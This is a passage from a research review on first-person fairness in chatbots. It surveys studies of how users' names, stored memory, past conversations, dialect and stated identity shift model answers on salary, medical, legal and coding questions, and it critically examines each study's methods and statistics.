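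## When the cue comes from the user: names, memory and past conversations

Someone who asks a chatbot for career advice may have told it their name months earlier. If the software stored the name, the name becomes part of the prompt and can affect the advice. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) call fairness toward a chatbot's user first-person fairness. Third-person fairness concerns people whom a model judges, such as job applicants. First-person unfairness is hard for users to notice because they see only their own answers.

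The study comes from OpenAI and covers six of the company's models. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. It could get the name from Memory, a feature that saves facts for later conversations, or from Custom Instructions, a profile the user writes. The user's name was the most common entry in Memory.

### Replaying real requests under another name

Eloundou and colleagues applied the paired-prompt method to real chats:

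1. Take the first message of a chat. They used 1.1 million English messages from paying users, after removing personal details. They left out later messages, because a different first answer could have led the user to write something else.
2. Generate an answer with a name such as "Ashley" in the stored information, and another with a name such as "Anthony".
3. Have a second model, GPT-4o, judge whether the difference between the two answers fits a harmful stereotype.

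GPT-4o also sorted the messages into 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or giving career advice. Because a model analyzed the private chats, the researchers could measure bias without showing the chats to human raters.

A single pair of answers is weak evidence about a name's effect, since a chatbot can respond differently to the same prompt. One public request was for "5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT used the two meanings in different proportions for the names Ashley and Anthony. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

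To separate the effect of the name from chance, they subtract reversed stereotypes from stereotypes. For a request $x$, let $F(x)$ be the probability that a random pair of answers fits a harmful stereotype, and $R(x)$ the probability that it would fit one if the two users swapped answers. The score is

$$h(x) = F(x) - R(x)$$

Suppose a chatbot suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of the pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another quarter the reverse, so the score is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. If it suggests education to 60% of women and 40% of men, the score is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20.

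GPT-4o was a poor judge at first. When the prompt stated which group got each answer, it labeled nearly any difference harmful, and often still did after the researchers swapped the groups. They fixed this by withholding this information and asking the model which answer would be stereotypical for which group.

### Checking the ratings against people

The researchers then compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of human raters, using answers to publicly available prompts. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

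| Comparison | Correlation with people | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74.0% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 41.8% |

The last column is less informative, because the direction of a rating means little when the rating is close to zero. The correlation for gender comes from 50 pairs that the researchers chose to cover the whole range of ratings, while almost all pairs from ordinary chats would be rated near zero. It shows that GPT-4o ranks clear cases much as people do, but it doesn't show how many rare cases GPT-4o misses in a million chats.

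Eloundou and colleagues report that raters from other model families did not agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. Hispanic names are an exception in their results, since the largest Llama 3.1 model's ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, twice GPT-4o's. The low rates of racial stereotypes the study found are therefore less certain than its results for gender.

### Rates by model and task

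On a random sample of chats, the average gender score was below 0.1% for every model. This means that in 1,000 pairs of answers, stereotyped pairs would outnumber reversed pairs by less than one. Story writing had the highest score, at just over 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task. ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users, so even a score this low could affect many people.

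Ratings for race were generally lower than those for gender. Restaurant recommendations were an exception, because the model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian name. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of the answers, such as their accuracy or clarity, for either gender or race.

They did find small differences in style. In 52.1% of comparisons, GPT-4o judged the answer to the woman's name to be in simpler language, where 50% would mean no difference. But its judgments of simple language correlated only moderately with people's (0.48), so users might not notice any difference.

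Eloundou and colleagues also tested four of the models before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers. The hiring studies lacked this kind of comparison. On 18 tasks and a random sample of chats, the final models' ratings for harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times lower than those of the earlier versions. When asked "What is 44:4", the earlier version of GPT-4o mini mentioned infants to a user named Melissa and chromosomes to a user named Anthony. The final version told both users that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

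The example suggests part of the improvement may come from better answers in general. Once a model recognizes a division problem, the name is of little use in answering it. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce stereotypes in everyday chats even if alignment training makes models favor women in hiring decisions, as several researchers suspect.

Swapping names leaves the message unchanged, so the method can't detect differences that come from how people write or what they ask about. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and note that they tested only English, two genders and four racial groups.

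### Real conversations before the question

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used whole conversations as the cue. Their 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots came from PRISM, a dataset that records each person's demographics. They placed each conversation before a new question, such as whether the user should see a doctor about a two-day headache. Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion) answered yes or no, or gave a salary in dollars.

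The researchers wrote or checked the questions so that the right answer would not depend on who was asking. A doctor reviewed the medical ones. Some of the main differences were:

| Subject | Questions | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 102 | Both models tended to send non-White users to a doctor more often than White users, except those of mixed ethnicity |
| Legal | 100 | Llama 3 gave women and nonbinary people more favorable answers than men |
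| Government benefits | 100 | Both models told women and nonbinary people less often than men that they were eligible |
| Political facts | 132 | Both models gave more liberal answers to women and Hispanic users, and more conservative ones to Black users |
| Salary | 100 | Both models suggested less to non-White users, and Llama 3 suggested more to women than to men |

Older users got lower salary suggestions, more conservative answers and less advice to see a doctor. The two models' biases were similar on medical and political questions (correlations of 0.68 and 0.81) but tended to go in opposite directions on legal ones (−0.52).

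Kearney and colleagues also count how many questions show any significant difference between two groups. For Llama 3, almost half of the medical questions showed one between Black and White users. The average differences were smaller than this count might suggest. The largest average salary gap was just over 400 dollars. On the yes-or-no questions, the average shifts by gender and ethnicity were about 0.1 or less in log-odds, which would raise a 50% chance of a yes to at most about 52.5%.

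With thousands of conversations per question, even a tiny shift can be statistically significant. The researchers also picked the versions of the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain, where answers are easiest to change. For an ordinary user with a clear question, the conversation will probably affect the answer less.

Conversation topics could explain some of the differences. PRISM asked people to discuss their values or a controversial subject in two of its three conversation types. A user who has just defended conservative views may get a conservative answer because of those views, without the model inferring anything about age or race. Almost all the Black participants were from Africa, so a difference between Black and White users may be due to country rather than race. Some users may also have stated their identity outright.

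The study therefore gives good evidence that earlier conversation can shift factual answers, and that the shifts differ on average between groups. It doesn't show which part of the conversation is responsible, but later studies have investigated this by comparing types of cue on the same questions. A woman who is wrongly told she can't get a benefit suffers the same harm whether the model responded to her gender or to the topic she was discussing.

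### Guessing identity from a neutral question

A model could also guess a user's demographics from a question that contains no demographic cue. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, gave 18 models 212 questions such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" They asked each model to infer the user's gender, race, income level, location and education, with two options for each.

GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Larger models did not consistently guess more or less often than smaller ones. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rarely guessed gender or race but guessed at education for more than 95% of questions. Across models, the usual guess was a White, well-educated city dweller with a high income, and in most models also a man. When models guessed that the author was a woman, they often cited caregiving,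 empathy or planning.

These rates are hard to interpret because the prompt instructed the models to "decide on the best options" and did not offer "unknown" as an answer. Panda and colleagues argue that a human annotator would decline, but a person given the same instructions might also guess. A high rate may show that a model follows instructions, not that it makes assumptions about every user when answering ordinary questions.

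When the prompt told the models to avoid stereotypes and answer "Unknown" if there were no clear clues, they made almost no guesses about gender or race. Guesses about education, particularly that the author was highly educated, persisted more often. Most of the models can therefore avoid guessing when the prompt allows them to answer "Unknown".

#### Whether the guess affects the answer

To test whether a model's guesses about gender affect its answers, Panda and colleagues had three models answer each question normally, then again for a man and for a woman. They measured how close the normal answer was to each of the other two. If a model guessed "male" and its normal answer was close to the one for a man, they took this as a sign that the guess had shaped the answer.

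The differences were small. For questions that GPT-4.1 Mini attributed to men, the average distance was 0.93 to the answer for a man and 0.96 to the answer for a woman. These distances are surprisingly large for answers to the same question. If the scale is cosine, as is common, the values are more plausible as similarities, where a higher number means closer, and that would reverse the result.

Even if the distances are correct, the topic could explain the pattern. A question about investing may lead a model to predict that the user is male, and the standard answer may also resemble what the model writes for men. The model could produce that answer without predicting anyone's gender. A better test would change the model's internal estimate of the user's gender while keeping the question the same.

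### System prompt or user message

Information about a user can appear in the user's own message or in the system prompt, the instructions that a company's software places before the conversation and that users usually can't see. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether this placement affects outputs, using six models and 50 groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion, politics and health.

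In one experiment, each model wrote 200 words about every group for an audience from every group. A classifier then scored how negative each text was. If $s_{ij}$ is the negativity of a description of group $j$ written for audience $i$, the bias for group $j$ is

$$B_j = \max_i s_{ij} - \min_i s_{ij}$$

A value of 0 means the model describes the group equally negatively to every audience. The next table shows how much higher the average bias was when the audience appeared in the system prompt than in the user's message.

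| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google | 0.062 | 0.197 |

The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the larger Anthropic model. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, the model wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality". It described centrists in neutral terms when the user gave the same information in a message.

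Neumann and colleagues attribute the difference to placement, but the wording differed too. The user's message contained only "I am" followed by the identity, while the system prompt identified the user and also instructed the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". A model that followed this instruction would write a more partisan description wherever the instruction appeared. Using identical wording in both places would show how much of the effect comes from position.

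In another experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, including organ transplants. The user's stated identity had no bearing on the cases, but the rankings still changed with it, usually more when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote its answer in an imitation of African American English and ranked the cases differently than when the user's message gave the same identity. The measure covers only how much the order changed, so it doesn't show that any group got a worse ranking.

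In OpenAI's study, ratings for harmful gender stereotypes in GPT-4o mini were about twice as high when the name came from Memory as when it came from Custom Instructions. The text that accompanies Custom Instructions told the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests and that it should acknowledge the profile only when a request was directly related. This is nearly the opposite of the instruction Neumann and colleagues used, and it may explain part of the difference. Memory and Custom Instructions could differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this text.

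### Salary advice

Newer models still adjust salary advice to the user's gender. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) reports on 6,000 queries that stated the candidate's gender and 80,000 that signaled it only through a name. In the name-only queries, all four models recommended significantly higher salary targets for men's names than for women's, by 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations depending on the model.

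GPT-5.4-mini recommended negotiation ranges of $57,618 for men and $55,093 for women, a gap of about $2,500. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women, a gap of about $6,900. Because the gap varied so much between models, the researchers emphasize its consistent direction rather than its average size.

These gaps are much larger than those that Kearney and colleagues found, and for Llama 3 they are in the opposite direction. The models and cues also differ. A name signals gender directly, while a conversation about politics or values may signal it only weakly. The result is consistent, however, with Salinas and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-4 suggested lower salaries for women.

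A larger difference can be legitimate when the cue is relevant. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) compared requests from a new employee with requests from the employer, and GPT-4o's median recommendation differed by $23,000 between the two. Their advice should differ because an employee wants a high opening figure and an employer wants a low one. But a man and a woman with the same qualifications have the same interest in a high salary, and a lower target for the woman could cost her money.

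### Code for a described developer

Programming problems are a stricter test because software can check whether the answer works. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B 1,055 problems from programming competitions. Each prompt either included one of 18 descriptions of the developer, which combined gender (woman, man or nonbinary), country (Brazil, India or Spain) and experience (one or seven years), or gave no description.

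The descriptions often showed up in Gemini's output. Across all prompts, 65.6% of its outputs contained a greeting typical of a culture, such as "Olá", and about a third contained text in the developer's native language. Gemini referred to nationality more often in its reasoning (30.2%) than in its final response (8.6%). The researchers tried five ways of presenting the description and kept the one that produced the most such references, so these rates are probably higher than those of a typical coding assistant.

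#### Whether the code works

Gemini solved 67.6% of the problems with the neutral prompt and between 0.2 and 3.6 percentage points fewer with a description. Only the description of a nonbinary junior developer from India made a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. With that description, Gemini failed 78 problems it had solved with the neutral prompt and solved 40 it had failed.

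GPT-OSS did the opposite, solving 36.7% of the problems with the neutral prompt and an average of about 41% with a description. All 18 improvements were significant. Much of this gain seems to come from finishing more answers. GPT-OSS ran out of space on 275 problems with the neutral prompt and on an average of 203 with a description. The published percentages match fractions of all 1,055 problems, so they apparently count missing answers as failures. Among finished answers, accuracy was 49.6% with the neutral prompt and about 51% with a description.

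This second comparison isn't perfect either, because most of the missing answers were to hard problems and different problems were missing each time. But it suggests that the descriptions mainly changed how often GPT-OSS finished answering. The study has no control with an irrelevant description, such as one saying the developer enjoys hiking, so any short introduction might have had the same effect.

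#### Whether the code is easy to maintain

The clearest result is in the maintainability index of Gemini's code. This index is based on a program's length and complexity, and a higher score means the code should be easier to modify. The neutral prompt scored 75.6. Scores averaged about 7.4 points lower for junior developers and 3.1 points lower for senior ones. The paper's abstract calls these effects negligible, but its detailed results class most of the effects for junior developers as medium and two as large. GPT-OSS showed no significant differences.

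The lower scores don't necessarily mean worse help. Gupta and colleagues suggest that Gemini wrote longer, more explanatory code for junior developers, which a beginner may find easier to follow. Comments in Portuguese or Spanish can also lengthen a program and affect the index without changing how the program runs.

Among junior developers from Spain, Gemini's score was 65.8 for women, 67.0 for men and 69.0 for nonbinary people. These differences are smaller than most of those between junior and senior developers, but they are harder to justify because gender, unlike experience, is not relevant to how much explanation someone needs.

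### When adapting to the user helps

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that adapting to demographics might sometimes give users better answers on average. For example, suppose that 60% of users named Ashley who ask the ambiguous question about "ece" mean early childhood education. A model that always follows the name would give the right kind of project to 60 out of 100, but the other 40 would get a stereotyped answer that doesn't help. Offering projects of both kinds would serve all 100, though the answer would be slightly longer. A guess based on a name makes more sense when the model has to choose and a mistake is easy to correct.

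Guessing a user's identity does little to help a chatbot answer questions about benefits and legal rights. If the user has supplied all the facts that determine eligibility, inferring gender can only add errors. Sex and age matter for some medical questions, but a chatbot that needs to know them can ask instead of guessing.

Adaptation also works better when users can see and change the information behind it. ChatGPT users can delete a stored memory or turn the feature off, but they can't delete what the model infers from their dialect or earlier questions, and they may not know that it affected the answer. A Brazilian developer who gets comments in Portuguese can see the change and ask for English, but a woman who gets a lower salary target would have to ask again under a man's name to discover the difference.

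## Different signals of the same group compared

Most of the experiments so far use one kind of cue and then report a result about race or gender. This is justified only if another cue for the same group would have given a similar result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, the current version of their study of inconsistent cues. Construct validity, a term from psychology, means that a measurement captures what it is supposed to.

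They took health, salary and legal questions from Kearney and colleagues and varied details such as the city, which gave 14,440 questions. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), OLMo 2 (7 billion) and GPT-5.2 answered each one without a cue and then with four kinds of cue:

- **Names.** A stored note gives the user's name. The names come from three published lists.
- **Dialect.** GPT-5 nano translated the questions into African American English (AAE). A native speaker checked all 546 translated phrases and corrected two.
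- **Chat history.** An earlier conversation by a Black or White American precedes the question. The conversations come from two datasets, PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset.
- **Stated identity.** A stored note describes the user, for example as "a Black male", in one of 23 wordings.

### Correlating the shifts

For each question $i$ and cue $c$, the researchers subtract the uncued answer from the average answer with the cue:

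$$d_{c,i} = \bar{y}_{c,i} - \bar{y}_{0,i}$$

Suppose a model outputs a salary of $90,000 for a job when the prompt contains no information about the user. With Black names it outputs $91,000 on average, and with the question in AAE it outputs $88,000. The shifts are +$1,000 and −$2,000. The researchers calculate these shifts for every question, which produces a list of thousands of shifts for each cue, and then compute the correlation between pairs of lists. If two cues convey the same information about the user, they should raise and lower the answers to the same questions.

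| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, two name lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, two chat datasets | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and stated identity | 0.84 |
| Same group, chat history and other cues | 0.70 |
| Same group, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |

The three name lists share few names but produce almost identical shifts. Across different kinds of cue, the correlation for the same group averages only 0.66. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the way a prompt signals identity affects the answers more than which group it signals.

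### What these correlations can't show

Adding a constant to every number in a list doesn't change its correlation with another list. Suppose the shifts for White users on four jobs are +1,000, −500, +2,000 and 0 dollars, and those for Black users are −2,000, −3,500, −1,000 and −3,000. The correlation is 1, although Black users get $3,000 less on every job. The 0.98 in the table is compatible with a large outcome gap. A low correlation also doesn't prove that the average gaps differ, since two cues can affect different questions and still produce the same average gap.

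Chance can also create agreement, because all the shifts for a question are measured from the same uncued answer, which GPT-5.2 gave only once. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of saying yes to a question, whatever the cue. Its averages over 100 Black names and over 100 White names will both be close to 0.7. If the uncued answer is yes, both shifts are about −0.3, and if it is no, both are about +0.7. The two lists of shifts will match almost perfectly across questions even though neither cue had any effect.

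Dialect is at a disadvantage here because each question had only one AAE version, so the answer to that version is also subject to chance. In the same example, dialect's correlation with the name cues would be about 0.7.

The researchers judged that the shifts vary enough between questions to be worth correlating, because their standard deviation was at least 0.14. But a yes-or-no answer that is yes 98% of the time has that standard deviation by chance alone. Chance can't explain the whole pattern, since the chat histories also covered 100 conversations per racial group and the shifts they produced still agreed only moderately with those from the other cues. Asking the uncued questions many more times would show how much of the pattern is real.

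### Gaps that change direction

Outcome gaps provide more direct evidence. For each cue, in each of nine combinations of model and task, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, so a ratio of 1 means no gap. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. They found the same number of reversals for gender.

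In OLMo's salary advice, the ratio was 0.92 with one cue and 1.006 with another, so an auditor using the first would conclude that Black users get 8% less, and one using the second that they get slightly more. Other differences between cues were smaller. In Llama's legal advice, the ratios ranged from 0.950 to 1.000, so whether an auditor found a gap at all would depend on the cue. Across all models and tasks, the ratios for race stayed between 0.92 and 1.08.

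The kind of cue changed the answers more than that. In a smaller test with 150 questions per task, GPT-5.2 advised between 72% and 92% of users to seek medical care, depending on the cue condition. Its average salary suggestion ranged from $81,700 to $93,600.

The researchers also estimate how often an audit that used a single cue would be wrong. They classified the result for each cue (for race, as favoring Black users, favoring White users, or showing no difference) and compared it with the most common result for that model and task. The two differed in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The paper describes this as misstating the direction of the gap, but these percentages include cases where one cue shows no difference and most of the others show one.

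The "majority" is also weaker than the word suggests. In two of the nine combinations for race, only three of the eight cues agreed with it. The three name lists count as separate cues and nearly always agree with each other, so it is unsurprising that names rarely differ from the majority while dialect differs from it in six combinations. The 32% figure is best read as a rough sign of instability, and the reversals are the stronger result.

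### Why a similar study found strong agreement

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* compares six cues across seven models and more than 10.5 million answers. Four of the cues are a name or a stated identity, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two are a human conversation and a conversation generated by a language model. The tasks include Kearney and colleagues' questions, true and false medical claims, moral judgments of Reddit posts, and writing about political issues. The paper reports correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues.

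These correlations are between the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues compare shifts from the uncued answer. Suppose a model suggests salaries of $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 for four jobs. One cue shifts them by +$1,000, −$1,000, +$1,000 and −$1,000, and another shifts them by the opposite amounts. The shifts have a correlation of −1, but both cues leave the jobs in the same order, so the answers have a rank correlation of 1. An engineer's salary exceeds a clerk's under any cue, and that alone produces high agreement. Salary questions had the highest correlations in this study, all above 0.98. The study also has no dialect cue, which agreed least with the rest in the other experiment.

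On outcome gaps, the two studies point the same way. The researchers tested 24 combinations of a task with gender, race or age and counted how many showed a significant difference between groups:

| Cue | Combinations with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Human conversation | 9 of 24 |
| Identity stated by the user | 20 of 24 |

Only two of the nine differences found with human conversations appeared in the same form with any other cue. On the Reddit posts and the political writing task, the racial difference reversed between conversations and stated identities. Older users were told to ask for up to $5,000 more, but only when the prompt stated their age. Kearney and colleagues had found lower suggested amounts for older users when past conversations were the only cue.

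A large effect of stated identity isn't always a fault, since a user who mentions their age before asking about pay may well want the model to consider it. The significance tests also make it too easy to find a significant difference, because they count every answer separately although each group had only five names or five conversations. The researchers did not control what the conversations were about, so an apparent gender gap could come from the topics of a few conversations.

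A stated identity had more effect in the user's message than in the system prompt, whereas Neumann and colleagues found the reverse. Their system prompt also included an instruction to stay true to the identity, which could easily explain the disagreement.

### Whether the model recognizes the group

Tonneau and colleagues propose two reasons why cues disagree. One is that some cues barely signal the group. They gave the models the same prompts and asked for the user's race, with "Unknown" allowed only if the text held no meaningful clue. The share of prompts with a Black cue that each model labeled Black was:

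| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names (range over three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Chat history (range over two datasets) | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

Without any cue, Llama and OLMo guessed White almost every time, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown". A low rate therefore means that the cue didn't override the model's default answer, not that it carried no racial information. OLMo never labeled a writer of AAE as Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. It may have reacted only to the wording.

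Models can also identify some groups more reliably than others. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave models résumés with a name, a title, pronouns and affiliations chosen to suggest one of six groups. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time. They identified the White versions only 8% of the time, and most of their other answers were that the group couldn't be determined. A comparison between "Black" and "White" résumés may therefore compare a candidate whose race the models can identify with one whose race they usually can't.

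A weaker signal can produce a larger gap. In *EduFair-Bench* (2026), which tests AI tutors, Llama 3.1 8B showed very little bias when the prompt stated the student's identity and more when it gave only a name. GPT-5-mini showed the opposite pattern.

### What else the cue changes

The other proposed reason is that cues also change the text in other ways. Tonneau and colleagues measured this with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of American schooling needed to read a text. The plain questions averaged about grade 6. A chat history raised the grade by around five and a name raised it by about one, while AAE lowered it by 0.65.

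They then used a regression to separate three influences on the answer:

$$y_{ic} = \alpha_i + \beta\,\text{inferred}_{ic} + \gamma\,\text{cued}_{c} + \delta\,\text{grade}_{ic} + \varepsilon_{ic}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the usual answer to question $i$, "inferred" is the race the model guessed, "cued" is the race the researchers intended, and "grade" is the reading level. For salaries, the estimates were:

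| Model | Model infers Black rather than White | Cue is Black rather than White | One grade harder to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | +$427 | +$164 | +$110 |
| OLMo 2 | +$339 | +$150 | +$400 |
| GPT-5.2 | +$1,239 | +$238 | −$254 |

Reading level was a significant predictor in all nine combinations of model and task, and inferred race was significant in seven. In those seven, inferred race had a larger effect than intended race. This fits the idea that a cue affects outputs partly through the model's inferences about the user.

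These coefficients don't support many further conclusions. With millions of prompts, even tiny effects are statistically significant, and in Llama the three influences explained less than 5% of the variation around each question's usual answer. Reading level also stands in for everything else that a chat history adds, such as length and a cheerful tone. Controlling for length, tone, politeness and sentence structure reduced the effect of inferred race on Llama's legal advice from 4.1 percentage points to 0.4. In OLMo, nearly every inference of "Black" came from a stated identity, so the regression can't separate the effect of the inference from the effect of the statement.

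The résumés in Keita and colleagues' main test differed in wording as well as in names. A man might be described as "technical" and a "technical lead", while a woman with the same work history was described as "understanding" and a "people manager". Five models, each acting as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior one, estimated average salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for the men in all ten combinations of model and role.

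The researchers then varied the wording of the descriptions independently of the name, title and pronouns in 300 of the résumés. Masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight cases they tested, but a male name, title and pronouns did so in only four. Where this second effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. The rest came from the descriptions, and a recruiter could reasonably treat "technical lead" as information about the job.

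### Topics in past conversations

A chat history adds more text than any other cue, so it leaves the most room for explanations other than demographics. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) placed about 34,500 real conversations before a sample of Kearney and colleagues' questions. They compared demographics, topic, emotion, politeness and readability as predictors of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B.

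The gaps between groups were small. Where salary differences were significant, the two groups furthest apart differed by about $360 on average and never by more than $571. On the yes-or-no questions, the largest gap was about 2.5 questions out of 50. By contrast, salary suggestions from two individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000.

Topic was generally the best predictor. Conversations about luxury travel raised salary suggestions, while those about job searches or tight budgets lowered them. Some effects are hard to explain, such as more advice to see a doctor after a chat about pets. In about three quarters of the conversations in the larger dataset, participants started from a prepared opening prompt. The researchers say these prompts were assigned at random, which makes it unlikely that the topic effects merely reflect who chose which topic.

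The models don't seem to infer who the user is. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, to infer seven characteristics from each PRISM conversation. It did better than always guessing the most common group for only two, gender and English proficiency. Classifiers trained on the internal activations of Llama and Gemma did only slightly better than guessing in some layers.

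Topic can still produce a gap between groups, because groups talk about different things. Younger people in PRISM discussed job searches more often, which may be why they got slightly lower salary suggestions in this study. But the evidence that topic explains the demographic gaps is weaker than the title suggests. Adding topic to the regressions reduced the influence of demographics by only about 14%. In PRISM, Gemma's suggestions for two users from the same group differed by $1,678 on average if they had discussed different topics and by $1,494 if they had discussed the same one, so most of the variation must come from something more specific than the broad topic.

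### Cultural characteristics instead of names

Names give no consistent signal of age or wealth. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) therefore used characteristics instead, such as "Person A prays namaz" for a Muslim or "has wrinkles" for an older person. They began with 140 candidate cues from a database of common-sense associations and had 110 people say which group, if any, each one suggested. Sixty cues passed, but none for race did, so the benchmark leaves race out.

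The questions follow the format of BBQ. For eight open-weight models, the average results on the ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is the right answer, were:

| Cue | Correct ("unknown") | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Group stated | 87% | 0.05 |
| Characteristic only | 27% | 0.31 |

Replacing the characteristics with neutral facts, such as owning a blue pen, brought accuracy back to at least 93%, so the format had not caused the drop.

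The bias score multiplies the share of answers that name a person by how far those answers lean toward the stereotype. In both rows, roughly 70% of the answers that named someone followed the stereotype, as calculated from the averages. The characteristics mainly made the models more likely to name someone. A model may treat the mention of wrinkles in a prompt as relevant to the question, and mentioning a blue pen doesn't test this because a pen suggests nothing about anyone's memory.

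Of the six kinds of group in the benchmark, caste had the highest bias score (0.60). The three commercial models scored much better overall, at 0.10 or lower, although GPT-5-mini answered "unknown" only 42% of the time.

Five demonstrations together with a fairness instruction cut the open-weight models' average score from 0.31 to 0.06, while the instruction alone cut it to 0.13. Caste bias remained at 0.23. The demonstrations may have taught the models to answer "unknown" too readily, as an instruction did with GPT-3 in Si and colleagues' experiment. Vedula and colleagues would not have noticed this, because their accuracy score excludes "unknown" responses to questions with a clear answer.

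### Limits of the comparisons

Nearly all of these tests force the model to answer with a single word or number. A chatbot's usual answer has room for caveats and follow-up questions, which could narrow a gap or add one in tone. But the disagreement between cues doesn't seem to depend on the format. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that stating a Black identity and writing in AAE shifted open-ended answers in opposite directions.

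The categories are mostly American. Tonneau and colleagues cover only Black and White users, and their gender results come from the same prompts. *ImplicitBBQ* reports severe caste bias, which suggests how much such a selection can miss.

The dialect comparison lacks a White-marked dialect. Tonneau and colleagues compare AAE with the original questions in standard English, while their other cues compare a Black signal with a White one, so some of the disagreement between dialect and names may come from the different reference point. They rightly argue that a White dialect would bring in region and class, but AAE can suggest class too. Adding Appalachian English, as Hofmann and colleagues did in their matched-guise tests, would at least show how much of the gap another nonstandard English would cause.

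### Choosing cues for a test

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the result for each one separately, along with the range, instead of a pooled figure. They also recommend checking how strongly each cue signals a group, and what else the cue changes, before drawing conclusions about that group. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend testing several answer formats and planting a gap of known size to see whether the test detects it. In their own triage rankings, they estimated a planted gap of 0.50 positions at 0.48 and one of 0.10 at 0.08, but could not distinguish the smaller gap from zero.

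Testing more kinds of cue isn't always better, though. An employer whose software sends a model names and résumés needs to know how those affect the model's output, and a result for dialect won't change that answer. A chatbot company has to consider every kind of cue, since its users have names, write in dialects and return after months of earlier conversations. Disagreement between cues is mainly a problem for broader claims. A test with 200 names can support the claim that a model recommends lower salaries to people with certain names, but saying the same about Black users in general requires testing several kinds of cue.
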